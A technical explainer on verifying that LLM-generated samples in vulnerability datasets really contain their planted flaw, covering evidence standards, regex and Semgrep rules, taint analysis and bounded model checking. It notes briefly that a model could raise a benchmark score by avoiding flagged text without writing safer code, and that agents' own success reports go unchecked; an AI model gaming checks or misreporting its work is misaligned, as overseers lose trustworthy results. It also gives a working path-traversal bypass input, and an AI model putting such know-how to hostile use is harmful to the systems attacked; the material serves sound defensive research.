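# How to verify that generated code contains the security flaw it was meant to contain

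## What has to be shown before a sample counts as flawed

A vulnerability dataset is a collection of programs or program fragments, each labelled with the security weakness it contains. Most labels come from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of numbered weakness types maintained by the non-profit MITRE. Researchers have long taken the code from real projects or written small programs around a known weakness, but many now use a large language model to write it. They give the model a program or a description, tell it to include a particular weakness, and add the output to the dataset under that weakness's label. The requested weakness is the sample's planted flaw, and the same code without it is the clean twin.

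A verifier is the whole procedure, whether one check or several, that accepts or rejects a sample as containing its planted flaw. A false accept occurs when the verifier accepts a sample that lacks the flaw, and a false reject occurs when it rejects a sample that has it.

### Who needs the check

People who build tests for vulnerability detectors need to check that their flawed samples are actually flawed. For the benchmark in *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote pairs of flawed and repaired functions, GPT-4o assessed each pair, and the first author reviewed the remaining pairs. If the "flawed" half of a pair is harmless, a detector that correctly does not flag it is marked wrong.

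People who build training data have the same problem with more samples. Some want examples to train a detector, while others want to train agents that repair vulnerabilities. *CyberForge* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) plants flaws in real C and C++ projects for the second purpose. A model trained on bad samples can learn to treat harmless code as flawed without anyone noticing.

Other tests measure whether models write insecure code without being asked to. Each task in *SecureForge* (2026) starts from a CWE entry, but a filtering step removes every mention of attacks and weaknesses, so the model under test is given an ordinary coding job. The result from Semgrep, a program that scans source code for known bad patterns, alone determines whether the answer counts as insecure. As with deliberately planted flaws, the test has to establish whether each piece of code contains the CWE in question.

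### A request is no evidence

A sample needs to be checked even when the prompt explicitly asked for the flaw. *Secure-Instruct* (Li, Rabbi and colleagues, 2025) gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet a CWE description and a code example, and asked each model for ten vulnerable snippets for every pairing of a CWE with a programming language. Two code scanners, CodeQL and SonarQube, agreed on the flaw in 475 of the 1,560 resulting snippets, or 30%. Some of the other 1,085 are also flawed, because requiring both tools to agree discards flaws that only one can detect. Nobody knows how many, so a label based only on the prompt is unreliable.

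A model asked to write flawed code can fail by writing a filter that works, putting the dangerous call where no outside data reaches it, or breaking the program so badly that there is nothing left to attack. *Automated Vulnerability Injection in Smart Contracts Using Large Language Models* (Migliaccio, Natella and colleagues, 2026) told the model to mark the line it changed with the comment `VULN HERE`. The comment helps a reviewer find the change, but it is only the model's claim that the flaw is there. Of 193 distinct candidates, 32 passed the full set of checks.

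Labels taken from the task are also unreliable. *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) covers 1,080 samples that GPT-4o wrote for tasks with one target CWE each, using a prompting method that has the model criticise and improve its own code. Human reviewers found the target weakness in 39% of the samples, so labelling every sample with its task's CWE would have been wrong for the other 61%.

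Generated code may also contain flaws that nobody asked for. *CWEEP* (2026) describes a scan of a hardware-design dataset in which a language model had planted bugs from 13 CWE types. The scanner raised alarms for three types outside that list. The researchers skipped the manual review, so these alarms are not confirmed flaws. It also raised no alarms for one of the 13 types, and the researchers suspect that the scanner was too selective.

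### The running example

Suppose a web application keeps downloadable files in one folder and has a function that returns a file by name. This is the flawed version, `files.py`:

```python
import os

BASE_DIR = "/srv/app/files"

def read_user_file(name):
    name = name.replace("../", "")
    path = os.path.join(BASE_DIR, name)
    with open(path) as f:
        return f.read()
```

The weakness is path traversal, which MITRE's *CWE-22* calls "Improper Limitation of a Pathname to a Restricted Directory". A program has this weakness if it builds a path from outside input, is meant to keep the path under one directory, and fails to neutralise the special elements that can lead it elsewhere. GCVE's *CWE 22* reproduces this definition in a public vulnerability database.

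Line 6 is meant to neutralise them by removing `../`, which means "one directory up". But Python's `replace` goes through the string once, from left to right, and doesn't recheck the result. `....//secret.txt` contains one `../` in the middle, and removing it leaves `../secret.txt`. Line 7 appends that to the base directory, so `open` opens `/srv/app/secret.txt`.

The clean twin, `files_clean.py`, does not try to clean the name at all. It works out where the path leads and then decides:

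```python
import os

BASE_DIR = "/srv/app/files"

def read_user_file(name):
    base = os.path.realpath(BASE_DIR)
    path = os.path.realpath(os.path.join(base, name))
    if os.path.commonpath([base, path]) != base:
        raise ValueError("path outside base directory")
    with open(path) as f:
        return f.read()
```

`realpath` resolves every `..` and every symbolic link. `commonpath`, according to the Python documentation, returns the longest common sub-path of the paths it receives, and for a file inside the folder that has to be the folder itself. (A cheaper test, whether the path starts with the characters `/srv/app/files`, would let through a neighbouring folder called `/srv/app/files_old`.)

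With a secret file at `/srv/app/secret.txt`, outside the folder, the two versions behave like this:

| Name supplied | `files.py` | `files_clean.py` |
|---|---|---|
| `report.txt` | returns the report | returns the report |
| `../secret.txt` | looks for `secret.txt` inside the folder, finds nothing | raises `ValueError` |
| `....//secret.txt` | returns the secret | looks for a subfolder named `....`, finds nothing |
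| `/srv/app/secret.txt` | returns the secret | raises `ValueError` |

In the second row, the textbook attack fails against the flawed function, so testing with that attack alone would miss the flaw. The last row shows a separate way to escape the base directory. According to the documentation for Python's *os.path*, if a component is an absolute path, `join` discards everything before it, including the base directory.

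### Six claims

"This sample is flawed" can stand for as many as six claims, and a verifier may have to establish any of them:

1. The code builds and still does its ordinary job.
2. The weak construct is present.
3. Input that an attacker controls reaches it.
4. Triggering it causes the harm.
5. The flaw is of the intended type and in the intended place.
6. The clean twin lacks it.

A check of one claim is easily mistaken for a check of the others. *LLM-based Vulnerable Code Augmentation* (2025) describes a pipeline that runs synthetic functions through a C/C++ or Python parser. Parsing shows that the code is well-formed, which is weaker than the first claim on the list. To check for the flaw itself, the pipeline uses a language model to judge a random subset of the functions.

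It is hard to plant a flaw without changing what the code otherwise does. An evaluator confirmed the intended change in 89 of Migliaccio and colleagues' contracts, but they then lost 45 of these because the model had altered something else as well. In one recurring pattern, the edit completely replaced a function's behavior. For example, a *Kill* function no longer terminated the contract. Some makers of training data for coding agents accept a planted bug precisely when it makes a test fail. For a planted vulnerability, Lbath and colleagues instead require the altered program to pass every unit test, and the weakness may surface only under hostile input.

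A weak construct can be present in code without an attacker being able to reach it. *GraftyVul* (Ram, Horner and colleagues, 2026) uses "source" for the point where untrusted data enters the program and "sink" for the place where that data reaches the sensitive operation. In `files.py`, the source is the parameter `name` and the sink is `open`. If the only caller in the application passes the fixed string `"report.txt"`, line 6 is just as weak as before, but no attacker can exploit it.

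Whether the flaw causes harm also depends on the environment the code runs in. If the server process has no permission to read anything outside its folder, `open` raises an error when the path leads outside it. A reviewer who sees only the function cannot tell what the process is allowed to read.

The last row of the table above shows why the claim about type and place matters. An attacker who sends `/srv/app/secret.txt` gets the secret through path traversal (CWE-22), the planned weakness, but line 6 has nothing to do with it. The attack still works if that line is deleted or perfectly repaired. A verifier that only checks whether the secret leaks would accept a sample in which the model had written a sound filter and failed to plant anything. The CWE number doesn't distinguish this sample from one with the planted flaw either. MITRE places CWE-22 at its "Base" level, which is mostly independent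 of any particular technology, and the category is broad enough to cover many mechanisms.

The clean twin can't be assumed to be clean until someone has checked it. According to the change history in GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a MITRE contributor identified a weakness in the "good code" of CWE-22's own Python example in 2024. A language model can also produce a faulty clean example. No finite set of attacks can prove that a program has no flaws, but a verifier can reasonably establish that the twin lacks the target flaw. Firouzi and Ghafari likewise point out that the samples they count as secure may contain other weaknesses.

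### How a check settles a claim

Static analysis examines code without running it. It can be as simple as searching for the text `replace("../"` or as elaborate as tracing `name` from line 5 to line 8. Dynamic analysis runs the code and observes the result. Static analysis suits questions about what the code contains and how its parts connect, but dynamic analysis is better for testing the claim about harm.

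Showing a flaw by running the code requires an input and a rule. An input that triggers the flaw, or a script that delivers it, is a proof of vulnerability (PoV), which many papers call a "proof of concept". In the running example, the PoV is the name `....//secret.txt`. The oracle is the rule for deciding from an observation whether the flaw was triggered. *Taint-Style Vulnerability Detection and Confirmation for Node.js Packages Using LLM Agent Reasoning* (2026) uses a separate oracle for each flaw type. A code-injection exploit must trigger a predefined marker function, and a path-traversal exploit must read and print a file prepared for the purpose. A differential check runs the same PoV on the flawed code and on its clean twin, and accepts the sample only if the PoV succeeds on the flawed code and fails on the twin.

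For C and C++, sanitizers provide a ready-made source of observations. A sanitizer is checking code that the compiler adds to a program to report memory errors and undefined behaviour at run time. Sanitizers would not help with `files.py`, because opening the wrong file is a valid operation at the machine level. Security writers also use "sanitize" to mean cleaning input, which is what line 6 is meant to do, but code that does this is a filter.

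Precision and recall measure how good a verifier is. Precision is the share of accepted samples that do contain their flaw, and recall is the share of flawed samples that the verifier accepts. Firouzi and Ghafari measured a precision of 0.67 and a recall of 0.34 for CodeQL on their 1,080 samples. About 421 of those samples were flawed, so these figures imply that CodeQL accepted roughly 214 samples, 143 correctly and 71 falsely, and missed 278 flawed ones. Yield is the share of all generated samples that a verifier accepts. It measures neither precision nor recall, since a verifier that accepts everything has a yield of 100%.

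### The evidence ladder

How much of this does a typical dataset establish? Nong, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis*, assembled 1,522 papers, read 111 of them closely, and arranged the evidence they found in an order that runs from asserting a vulnerability to demonstrating one. They call it the evidence ladder. Applied to the file-reading function, it looks like this:

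| Evidence | In the example | Establishes | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata | "CWE-22, `files.py`, line 6" | someone assigned a category | everything about the code |
| Labelled code | the listing, tagged "vulnerable" | someone asserted that this function is vulnerable | which statement, why, whether an attacker can reach it, whether the label is right |
| Patch | the difference between `files.py` and `files_clean.py` | a developer changed this code to fix the flaw | whether every changed line matters for security |
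| Running PoV | `....//secret.txt` returns the secret | the behaviour is reachable in the tested environment | whether other paths lead there too |

Written explanations and execution traces are two further kinds of evidence outside the ladder. A written explanation gives a reason for considering the code flawed, but the reason may be wrong, and in most recent datasets a model wrote it. An execution trace records what happened during a run, but someone must already have an input that triggers the flaw, and a person or program must still interpret the trace.

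A patch is weaker evidence for a planted flaw than for a real one. In a real project, a patch carries weight because someone responsible for the code took the trouble to change it. Even then, finding the right patch is not trivial. *ARVO* (2026), an atlas of more than 6,000 reproducible vulnerabilities in open-source software, reports that 89.4% of the patches its method located were correct. When one language model writes both the flawed version and the clean one, the difference between them is just another claim by that model, indicating where the flaw is supposed to be.

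Nong and colleagues count a label as verified if it was independently checked, by execution or by human review. By that standard, 23 of 24 executable datasets had verified labels, compared with 14 of the 36 code-sample datasets to which they could apply it. Part of this gap follows from the definitions, as they acknowledge, because a PoV that runs is its own check. Audits have put label accuracy below 60% in some widely used collections. Even a verified label does not certify the CWE number, the root cause, or the absence of other flaws in the sample, so a dataset can have fully verified labels while its claims about type, place and clean twin remain unchecked.

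People who collect vulnerabilities from the wild stop short of the highest standard of proof mostly because usable PoVs are scarce. *Real-World Usability of Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts* (2025) reports that 78.9% of publicly catalogued vulnerabilities have no available PoV, and that eight experts who tried 150 of those with one could reproduce only 42 directly. Scarcity is much less of an excuse for people who plant flaws, because they can choose a host program that already builds and has tests, as Ram and colleagues do.

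Some weaknesses, such as weak cryptography and hard-coded passwords, do not make a program misbehave in any way that a test can catch, so a verifier has to argue that they are harmful instead of demonstrating it. Nong and colleagues note that one execution-based benchmark uses a language-model judge for such cases.

### Which use needs which claims

No use needs all six claims to the same standard.

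| Claim | Test for detectors | Training data | Test of code-writing models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builds, does its job | yes | yes for agents; less pressing for detectors that only read code | yes |
| Weak construct present | yes | yes | yes |
| Attacker input reaches it | yes | yes | yes |
| Causes the harm | wherever the code can run | essential if success in training means triggering or stopping an exploit | wherever the code can run |
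| Intended type and place | yes, the scoring depends on it | type always; place if the model learns to locate flaws | type only |
| Clean twin lacks it | yes, to count false alarms | if the training uses pairs | no twin exists; a known secure solution can test the oracle |

In a detector benchmark, a mislabelled sample penalises the tools that classify it correctly. This is a reason for the verifier to be strict, even if it rejects many good samples. False rejects can also bias the benchmark, though. If the verifier rejects every flaw that a static analyser cannot detect, the benchmark will overstate how well static analysers perform.

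Training data tolerates the most error of the three, and opinions differ most about the standard it needs. A detector can probably learn something from a set with some wrong labels. An agent that practises repair tolerates less error because it learns from the result of the check. Lbath and colleagues keep only the practice runs that pass their differential check and ignore what the agent reports about its own success. With a faulty PoV, such a check would reward patches that repair nothing.

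In tests of code-writing models, the two errors matter about equally because the result is a rate and either error shifts it. It also matters whether the code does its ordinary job, because a function that does nothing is secure. CWEval, one of the two benchmarks that Li and colleagues use, therefore tests both security and correctness, and its combined score counts only code that passes on both.

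### The record to write first

Each claim on the list refers to the type, place or harm that a person intended. If nobody writes the intention down, the verifier can only compare the sample with itself, and whatever the code happens to do will count as the planted flaw. The intention therefore has to be recorded before any check. Ram and colleagues organise their pipeline this way. One agent writes a signature of the flaw (its mechanism, sink and data flow) and acceptance criteria. The agent that reviews the sample receives the criteria, but the agent that plants the flaw does not, so it cannot tailor the code to them.

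For the running example a sufficient record looks like this:

```text
CWE:             CWE-22, path traversal
Mechanism:       a single pass of replace() leaves a new "../" behind
File and line:   files.py, line 6
Source:          parameter "name", line 5; the caller passes it
                 unchanged from a web request
Sink:            open(path), line 8
Expected harm:   the caller receives the contents of a file
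                 outside /srv/app/files
Does not count:  an absolute path in "name" (escapes at line 7)
Clean twin:      files_clean.py
Ordinary tests:  "report.txt" returns that file's contents
                 "2026/report.txt" returns the file in the subfolder
                 a missing name raises FileNotFoundError
```

A few of these entries involve decisions. The source line contains an assumption, because nothing in `files.py` shows where `name` comes from. That can't be avoided if the dataset contains only bare functions, but if the claim about attacker input matters, the sample needs at least a small caller that reads a web request. The line number is also a convention. The flaw could be placed on line 6, where the filter is too weak, or between lines 7 and 8, where a check is missing. A missing check has no line of its own, so the builder has to choose one and score every detector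 by the same choice.

The ordinary tests also have to be chosen carefully, because both versions must pass them and the two handle some harmless file names differently. Given `docs/../report.txt`, the clean twin returns `report.txt` from the base folder, while the flawed version strips the `../` and looks for `docs/report.txt`. A test with that name would fail one of the two versions for a reason unrelated to security.

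## Checking by text pattern

Once the record is written, the easiest check is to search the sample for text that the planted flaw should have left in it. This is usually done with a regular expression, a formula that describes a set of character strings. For instance, `open\(` describes "open" followed by an opening parenthesis. The search doesn't need a compiler, a sandbox or even a complete program. A match alone shows only that the text is present, which is evidence that the sample contains the weak construct, but of little else.

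### Writing a pattern for the example

The hard part is choosing the text. Here are four candidates for the file-reading function:

| Rule | `files.py` (flawed) | `files_clean.py` |
|---|---|---|
| `open\(` | matches line 8 | matches line 10 |
| `open\([^)]*\bname\b` | no match | no match |
| flag any `open(` unless the code also replaces `../` | not flagged | flagged |
| `\.replace\(\s*["']\.\./["']\s*,\s*["']["']\s*\)` | matches line 6 | no match |

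The first rule looks for the sink, and both versions have to open a file.

The second rule requires the variable holding the user's input to appear inside the call. It would catch `open("names/" + name, "r")`, an example of path traversal in model-written code from *DeVAIC* (Cotroneo, De Luca and Liguori, 2024). It misses the flaw in `files.py` because the name passes through the variable `path` before reaching the call.

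The third rule treats the replacement of `../` as protection, so it misclassifies both samples. It rejects the flawed sample because that code contains the broken filter, and it accepts the clean twin as flawed because code with a proper path check doesn't need the filter.

Only the fourth rule separates the two, because it describes the mechanism in the record. That is still just one pair. A function that strips the name with `re.sub(r"\.\./", "", name)` has the same flaw and doesn't match. This code does match:

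```python
while "../" in name:
    name = name.replace("../", "")
```

The loop runs until no `../` is left, so `....//secret.txt` ends up as `secret.txt`. Accepting this sample would be a false accept, because the planted mechanism is gone. A pattern therefore needs testing on many flawed samples and their clean twins, preferably ones its author hadn't seen when writing it.

Scope matters too. If the verifier searches a whole project, an unrelated `replace` in another file will do for a match, so the search should cover only the file and function that the record names. Tools that read one line at a time also miss a call that runs over several lines. This version searches the whole text and returns line numbers:

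```python
import re

PATTERN = re.compile(
    r"""\.replace\(\s*["']\.\./["']\s*,\s*["']["']\s*\)""")

def matched_lines(source):
    return [source.count("\n", 0, m.start()) + 1
            for m in PATTERN.finditer(source)]
```

It returns `[6]` for `files.py` and an empty list for the clean twin. The verifier should store the line number and compare it with the record. A match on another line may be a second flaw or a coincidence, so someone should look at it.

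### Deriving patterns from examples

Cotroneo and colleagues wrote their rules more systematically. They took 240 flawed Python snippets covering 35 CWEs, replaced variable names with neutral ones such as `var0`, and compared pairs of snippets within broad categories of web weakness. When two snippets were more than 50% alike, they made the longest shared sequence into a rule, which gave them 85 rules in total.

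One of these uses text search to follow data, though crudely. It looks for `request.args.get()`, which reads a value from a web request. It then extracts the name of the variable that receives the value and searches for that variable as an argument to another function. It wouldn't flag `files.py`, where the value arrives as a function parameter.

Cotroneo and colleagues tested the tool on 500 snippets written by four AI code generators. Three evaluators labelled each snippet by hand and found 271 flawed. The tool reached a reported 94% for both accuracy and F1 score, which combines precision and recall. The researchers also stress that it works on incomplete code, since 13% of the snippets lacked import statements.

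That is a good result, but it probably overstates how well the method works, because the rules and the test prompts both came partly from a dataset called SecurityEval. The tool also reports only a broad category, not a CWE number. Path traversal shares its category with insecure temporary files and open redirects, so a hit doesn't show whether the code contains the intended type of flaw.

### The Insecure Code Detector

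The best-known detector of this kind is Meta's Insecure Code Detector. *Purple Llama CyberSecEval* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa et al., 2023) introduced a benchmark for how often language models write insecure code and used the detector to score it. The detector had rules for about 189 patterns related to 50 CWEs, in C, C++, C#, JavaScript, Rust, Python, Java and PHP.

Some rules are plain regular expressions, some use weggli, a search language for C and C++, and others use Semgrep, which matches the structure of code instead of raw characters. *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (2024) illustrates all three kinds with C's `strcpy`, a function that copies text without checking whether it fits. Bhatt and colleagues don't say how many rules are of each kind. They list Semgrep for every language except Rust, which weggli doesn't cover either, so the Rust rules are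 presumably regular expressions.

To measure the detector's accuracy, they labelled 50 model completions per language by hand as secure or insecure, which makes 400 if they did so for all eight languages. The detector had a precision of 96% and a recall of 79%. Figures for a single language are much less reliable. The benchmark put the average rate of insecure code at 30%. At that rate, about 15 of a language's 50 completions would be insecure, and one more miss would lower the recall for that language by almost seven points.

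Bhatt and colleagues consider this accuracy sufficient for judging a model's overall tendency across hundreds of test cases, which seems fair. But verifying planted flaws requires a verdict on each sample. A recall of 79% would discard about a fifth of the samples that contain the flaw, specifically those written in ways that no rule describes. The hand labels also recorded only whether code was insecure, not whether it had a particular CWE, and the detector's stated aim is to find insecure coding practices rather than specific vulnerabilities.

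Meta later turned the detector into a guardrail called CodeShield, which scans code as a model produces it. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes it as combining Semgrep and regular expressions to cover more than 50 CWEs, and doesn't mention weggli. CodeShield now scans in two tiers, a light one for all code and a more thorough one for whatever the first tier flags. It supports seven languages according to its page on PyPI, the public index of Python software, and eight according to Meta's documentation, *CodeShield*. Coverage within a language can be thin. *LLM-CSEC* (2025), a study of model-written C and C++, counted 23 rules for the two languages combined.

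Chennabasappa and colleagues report the same accuracy figures as in 2023, 96% and 79% on 50 completions per language, but credit them to a later edition of the benchmark. The identical figures and sample size suggest that Meta reused the 2023 measurement. Citing them for code from current models would require a new measurement.

### One detector in two roles

CyberSecEval used the same detector both to select code for its test prompts and to score the answers. Bhatt and colleagues ran it over open-source code to find insecure lines. For one set of tests, they gave the model under test the ten lines before each insecure line and asked it to continue. For another, they had a language model turn the surrounding code into a written instruction. According to Meta's current documentation, *secure code generation*, the benchmark still scores answers with this detector.

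Because the same rules produce the tests and check the answers, a weakness that no rule describes is missed in both. If a rule wrongly flags a harmless line, that line becomes a test, and a model that reproduces it fails. A model can also improve its score by avoiding the text the rules match, even if its code gets no safer. A developer could even pass nearly every test by putting CodeShield in front of a model, since that guardrail uses the same detector as the benchmark.

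The measured recall is also affected, because the 50 completions per language were answers to the benchmark's own prompts, which came from places where the detector had already found something. Recall on code from elsewhere is likely to be lower. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) reports such a gap with other analysers. Their recall was 80.0% to 93.8% on a benchmark whose tasks had been selected because analysers flag their solutions, but across all the benchmarks in the study they caught only a small part of the insecure code.

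The same problem arises in planted-flaw datasets if the model that plants the flaw has seen the verifier's pattern, or if a detector under test uses that pattern.

### How patterns fail

Patterns match comments and strings as readily as code. Language models like to explain their repairs, so a clean twin may contain this:

```python
# was: name.replace("../", ""), which let "....//" through
```

The fourth rule in the table matches that line, so it would mark a correct twin as flawed. Removing comments first helps, but it requires a proper tokenizer because a `#` can also occur inside a string.

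Aliases and reformatting cause the opposite error. After the first line below, a search for `hashlib.md5(` finds nothing:

```python
from hashlib import md5 as digest
stored = digest(password).hexdigest()
```

A change in layout alone can make a text pattern miss a flaw. Automatic formatters often put each argument on its own line and add a comma after the last one. The fourth rule allows for line breaks but not for that comma, so it would miss the flaw in a reformatted `files.py`.

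Some flaws consist of something that isn't there. Vallez, Sternfeld and colleagues (2025), in *From Model to Breach*, describe a model that got the same web-page task in two slightly different wordings, with 25 completions for each. With one wording, every completion was open to cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's text runs as code in a visitor's browser. The model had set up the Jinja template engine without its `autoescape` option. With the other, it used a Flask function that escapes input by default, and no completion was vulnerable. A pattern for this has to look for a call that lacks a word, for example `Environment\((?![^)]*autoescape)`, which matches if "autoescape" doesn't appear before the next closing parenthesis. It also matches this safe line:

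```python
env = Environment(loader=FileSystemLoader("templates"), autoescape=True)
```

The search stops too early because the next closing parenthesis belongs to `FileSystemLoader`. It does at least have a call to start from. A missing check on who owns an invoice is harder to find, because `return db.get_invoice(invoice_id)` looks the same whether the check is missing or in another file.

The last problem is dangerous calls that are used safely:

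```c
char buf[16]; strcpy(buf, "ok");
```

The text fits, and no attacker can change it. A rule for `strcpy` fires anyway.

*Fixed Detectors, Moving Code* (2026) ran Semgrep on real C and C++ code from before and after security fixes. Semgrep flagged 46.5% of the vulnerable cases and 47.9% of the fixed ones. The rules that fired most often match function names. The rule for `memset`, which fills a block of memory, fired on 3,837 vulnerable and 3,932 fixed cases, and the rule for string-copying functions fired on 1,208 and 1,246. Many fixes presumably add a check but leave the call in place, so these rules still match. Using only the rules in the security category made no real difference.

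This differs from the 94% and 96% above because of what the detectors had to tell apart. In the hand-labelled sets, the secure code was mostly different code, not a fixed version of the vulnerable code, and it often didn't contain the dangerous call. The fixed C and C++ cases are near-copies of the vulnerable ones. A clean twin is also a near-copy, so the results on real fixes are the better guide for a verifier.

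### When a pattern is enough

A pattern search can be enough when the flaw is a specific call that is visible in the code. Suppose the record says that `store_password` hashes passwords with MD5, an obsolete hash function. Python has only a few common ways to write that, including `hashlib.md5(...)` and `hashlib.new("md5", ...)`. Searching `store_password` for all of them gives decent evidence of whether the flaw is present, and a test run would add little. The search must be limited to that function because the same call is harmless elsewhere if it only makes a name for a cache file.

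Hard-coded secrets are even easier to check for if the builder picks the secret. The builder generates a random string, instructs the model to plant it, and searches for that string in the sample and in the clean twin. When the value isn't known in advance, a rule has to recognise secrets by their form or context. *35 more Semgrep rules* (2024), from the security firm Trail of Bits, includes a rule that reports long-term Azure access keys in YAML files. Rules like this can wrongly flag placeholders such as `"changeme"`.

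For path traversal, injection and most memory errors, a pattern can only be a quick filter before a better check. A filter should be broad, so the first rule in the table, `open\(`, is useful here. It can't tell the twins apart, but a sample that doesn't open any file can't have the flaw in the record and doesn't need a sandbox. CodeShield's light first tier does a similar job. In Meta's production use, it settled about 90% of inputs and passed only the rest to the thorough scan.

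The filter may discard samples that do contain the flaw, and discarded samples are never run or checked again. For example, if the model reads a file with `Path(path).read_text()` instead of `open()`, the pattern `open\(` doesn't match and the filter removes a valid sample from the dataset.

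## Checking by syntax tree, data flow and model checking

A text pattern matches characters, so comments, line breaks and trailing commas can mislead it. A parser uses the language's grammar to build a syntax tree, in which each node stands for one construct, such as an assignment, a call or a constant. A check can match nodes of this tree, follow a value through the program, or search the program's possible executions for an error.

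### From source code to a tree

Parsing takes two steps. A tokenizer splits the text into names, operators and constants, and discards comments. The parser then groups these tokens by the rules of the grammar. Line 6 of `files.py` turns into the following fragment, slightly simplified from what Python's own `ast` module produces:

```text
Assign                            line 6
├── target: Name "name"
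└── value:  Call
    ├── func: Attribute "replace"
    │   └── value: Name "name"
    └── args: Constant "../"
              Constant ""
```

The syntax tree has no node for the comment that the text search wrongly matched. The tree also stays the same if a formatter puts each argument on its own line. It contains the import statements, so a tool can work out that `digest` stands for `hashlib.md5`.

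*Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* explains that Bandit, an open-source scanner for Python, builds a syntax tree and runs security plugins on it. A plugin might compare the function name and arguments in each call node with a list.

Semgrep rules look like the code they search for. The author writes a piece of code with placeholders, and Semgrep compares its structure with the sample's. This rule describes the planted flaw:

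```yaml
rules:
  - id: single-pass-dotdot-filter
    languages: [python]
    severity: WARNING
    message: One pass of replace() can leave a new "../" behind
    patterns:
      - pattern: $X = $X.replace("../", "")
      - pattern-not-inside: |
          while "../" in $X:
              ...
```

At line 6, both the pattern and the code are assignments, so Semgrep matches `$X` to `name`. The right-hand side is a call to `replace` on that same variable with those two constants, as the pattern requires. The pattern excludes code inside a `while` loop that repeats until no `../` is left, but line 6 isn't in one, so it matches. The looping version, which the text pattern wrongly accepted, no longer matches. The clean twin doesn't match either, because it has no `replace` call.

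The rule still depends on what its author thought of. It misses `re.sub`. It also misses `cleaned = name.replace("../", "")`, because `$X` has to be the same variable on both sides. And it would match a function that strips `../` from a caption before showing it on a page, which is harmless. Path traversal requires the badly filtered name to reach `open`.

### Following a value from source to sink

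Taint analysis is the usual form of data-flow analysis in security. It marks the value at the source as tainted and works out, statement by statement, which other values depend on it. If a tainted value reaches a sink without passing through a filter, the tool reports the path. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (Hermann, Peldszus and Berger, 2026) surveyed 246 published security analysers and found data-flow analysis in 169, pattern matching in 40 and model checking in 4.

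For `files.py` the flow looks like this:

```text
line 5   name                            source
line 6   name.replace("../", "")         tainted, made from name
         name                            tainted, receives the result
line 7   os.path.join(BASE_DIR, name)    tainted, one argument is
         path                            tainted, receives the result
line 8   open(path)                      sink: report the flow
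```

GitHub's CodeQL is the best-known tool that does this. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) describes how it turns source code into a database that includes data-flow graphs. CodeQL then runs queries on the database, each aimed at a particular weakness.

The analysis needs more than the sample, starting with models of library calls. Python's `replace` is written in C, so there is no Python code to follow the value through. Someone must have recorded that its result depends on the string it was called on, and likewise for `os.path.join`. Without that record, the tool loses track of the value at line 6 or 7 and reports nothing. A tool can instead treat the result of every unknown call as tainted, but this causes more false alarms. Similar shortcuts exist for data structures, and Hermann and colleagues give the example of an analysis that taints a whole array as soon as one tainted value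 goes into it.

It also needs a source. A general-purpose query starts from places where outside data is known to enter, such as a web framework's request object. `files.py` contains none, so the sample needs its small caller here:

```python
from flask import Flask, request
from files import read_user_file

app = Flask(__name__)

@app.get("/download")
def download():
    return read_user_file(request.args["name"])
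```

The flow now begins at `request.args` and crosses from one function into another. Of the 191 analysers in the survey that examine data flow, 53 analyse only one procedure at a time, so they cannot trace this flow.

The list of filters causes the most trouble for planted flaws, because the flaw is often a filter that doesn't work. Suppose the analyser treats removing `../` as enough to make a path safe. It then stops tracking the taint at line 6 and reports nothing, so the verifier rejects a sample that does contain its flaw.

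The clean twin can cause the opposite error. `realpath` returns a path that still depends on `name`, so `path` stays tainted. The `commonpath` comparison doesn't change `path`, but only stops the function when the path lies outside the folder. To treat the later `open` as safe, the analyser needs a rule that the path is harmless on the branch where the comparison succeeds. Without that rule, it reports a flow to `open` on line 10, and the verifier accepts the clean twin as flawed. An analyser that has such a rule for `startswith` but not for `commonpath` will clear the version that lets through `/srv/app/files_old` and flag the sound one.

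For compiled languages, CodeQL often needs a successful build. In *LLM-CSEC*, it could analyse only the C and C++ files that compiled, and some model-written files failed to compile because of syntax errors, unsupported libraries or platform differences. CodeQL can analyse Python without a build, but the code still has to parse.

This matters most for the clean twin, which passes when the tool reports nothing, because the tool may also report nothing when the twin is too broken to analyse. In *Static Analysis Guidance*, a repair loop driven by Semgrep cut the share of flagged programs from one small model from 74.0% to 1.4%, but 52.0% of the resulting programs were unflagged and broken. A verifier should therefore record "not analysed" as a separate result and run the ordinary tests on the twin as well.

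### Searching executions up to a bound

Taint analysis shows that a value can travel from source to sink, but not whether any particular value does damage. Model checking searches for a damaging value. The checker translates the program and a property, such as "no write outside an array", into a logical formula that has a solution only if some execution breaks the property. A solver then looks for a solution.

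Loops are the obstacle, since a loop may run any number of times. A bounded model checker copies the loop body a fixed number of times and searches only executions that fit. ESBMC is a tool of this kind. This C fragment shows what the bound does:

```c
char buf[16];
int c, i = 0;
while ((c = getchar()) != '\n')
    buf[i++] = c;
```

The checker treats every character from `getchar` as an unknown. With a bound of 10, the last write goes to `buf[9]`, so there is no violation. With a bound of 17, the last write goes to `buf[16]`, one past the end. The solver finds 17 characters with no newline among them, and the checker returns a counterexample made up of those characters and the steps that lead to the bad write. The counterexample is nearly a finished PoV, because typing 17 letters into the real program should cause the same overflow.

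When the checker finds nothing, no input can break the listed properties within the bound, as long as the checker models the language and its libraries correctly. Testing can't guarantee this, because it covers only the inputs somebody tried. But the result at bound 10 doesn't cover the seventeenth pass, where the flaw is. Some checkers can also test whether any execution would exceed the bound. If no execution would, the bound doesn't limit the guarantee. On a large program, the checker may run out of time or memory before it reaches a verdict.

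The list of checked properties leaves out more flaws than the bound does. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of the tool's development, lists memory safety, arithmetic overflow and violated assertions as the properties checked for the FormAI datasets. Opening the wrong file violates none of these, and neither does SQL injection, in which an attacker's text becomes part of a database command. To check a C version of the file-reading function, the builder would have to write an assertion that the opened path lies under the base directory, and the result would depend on that assertion being correct.

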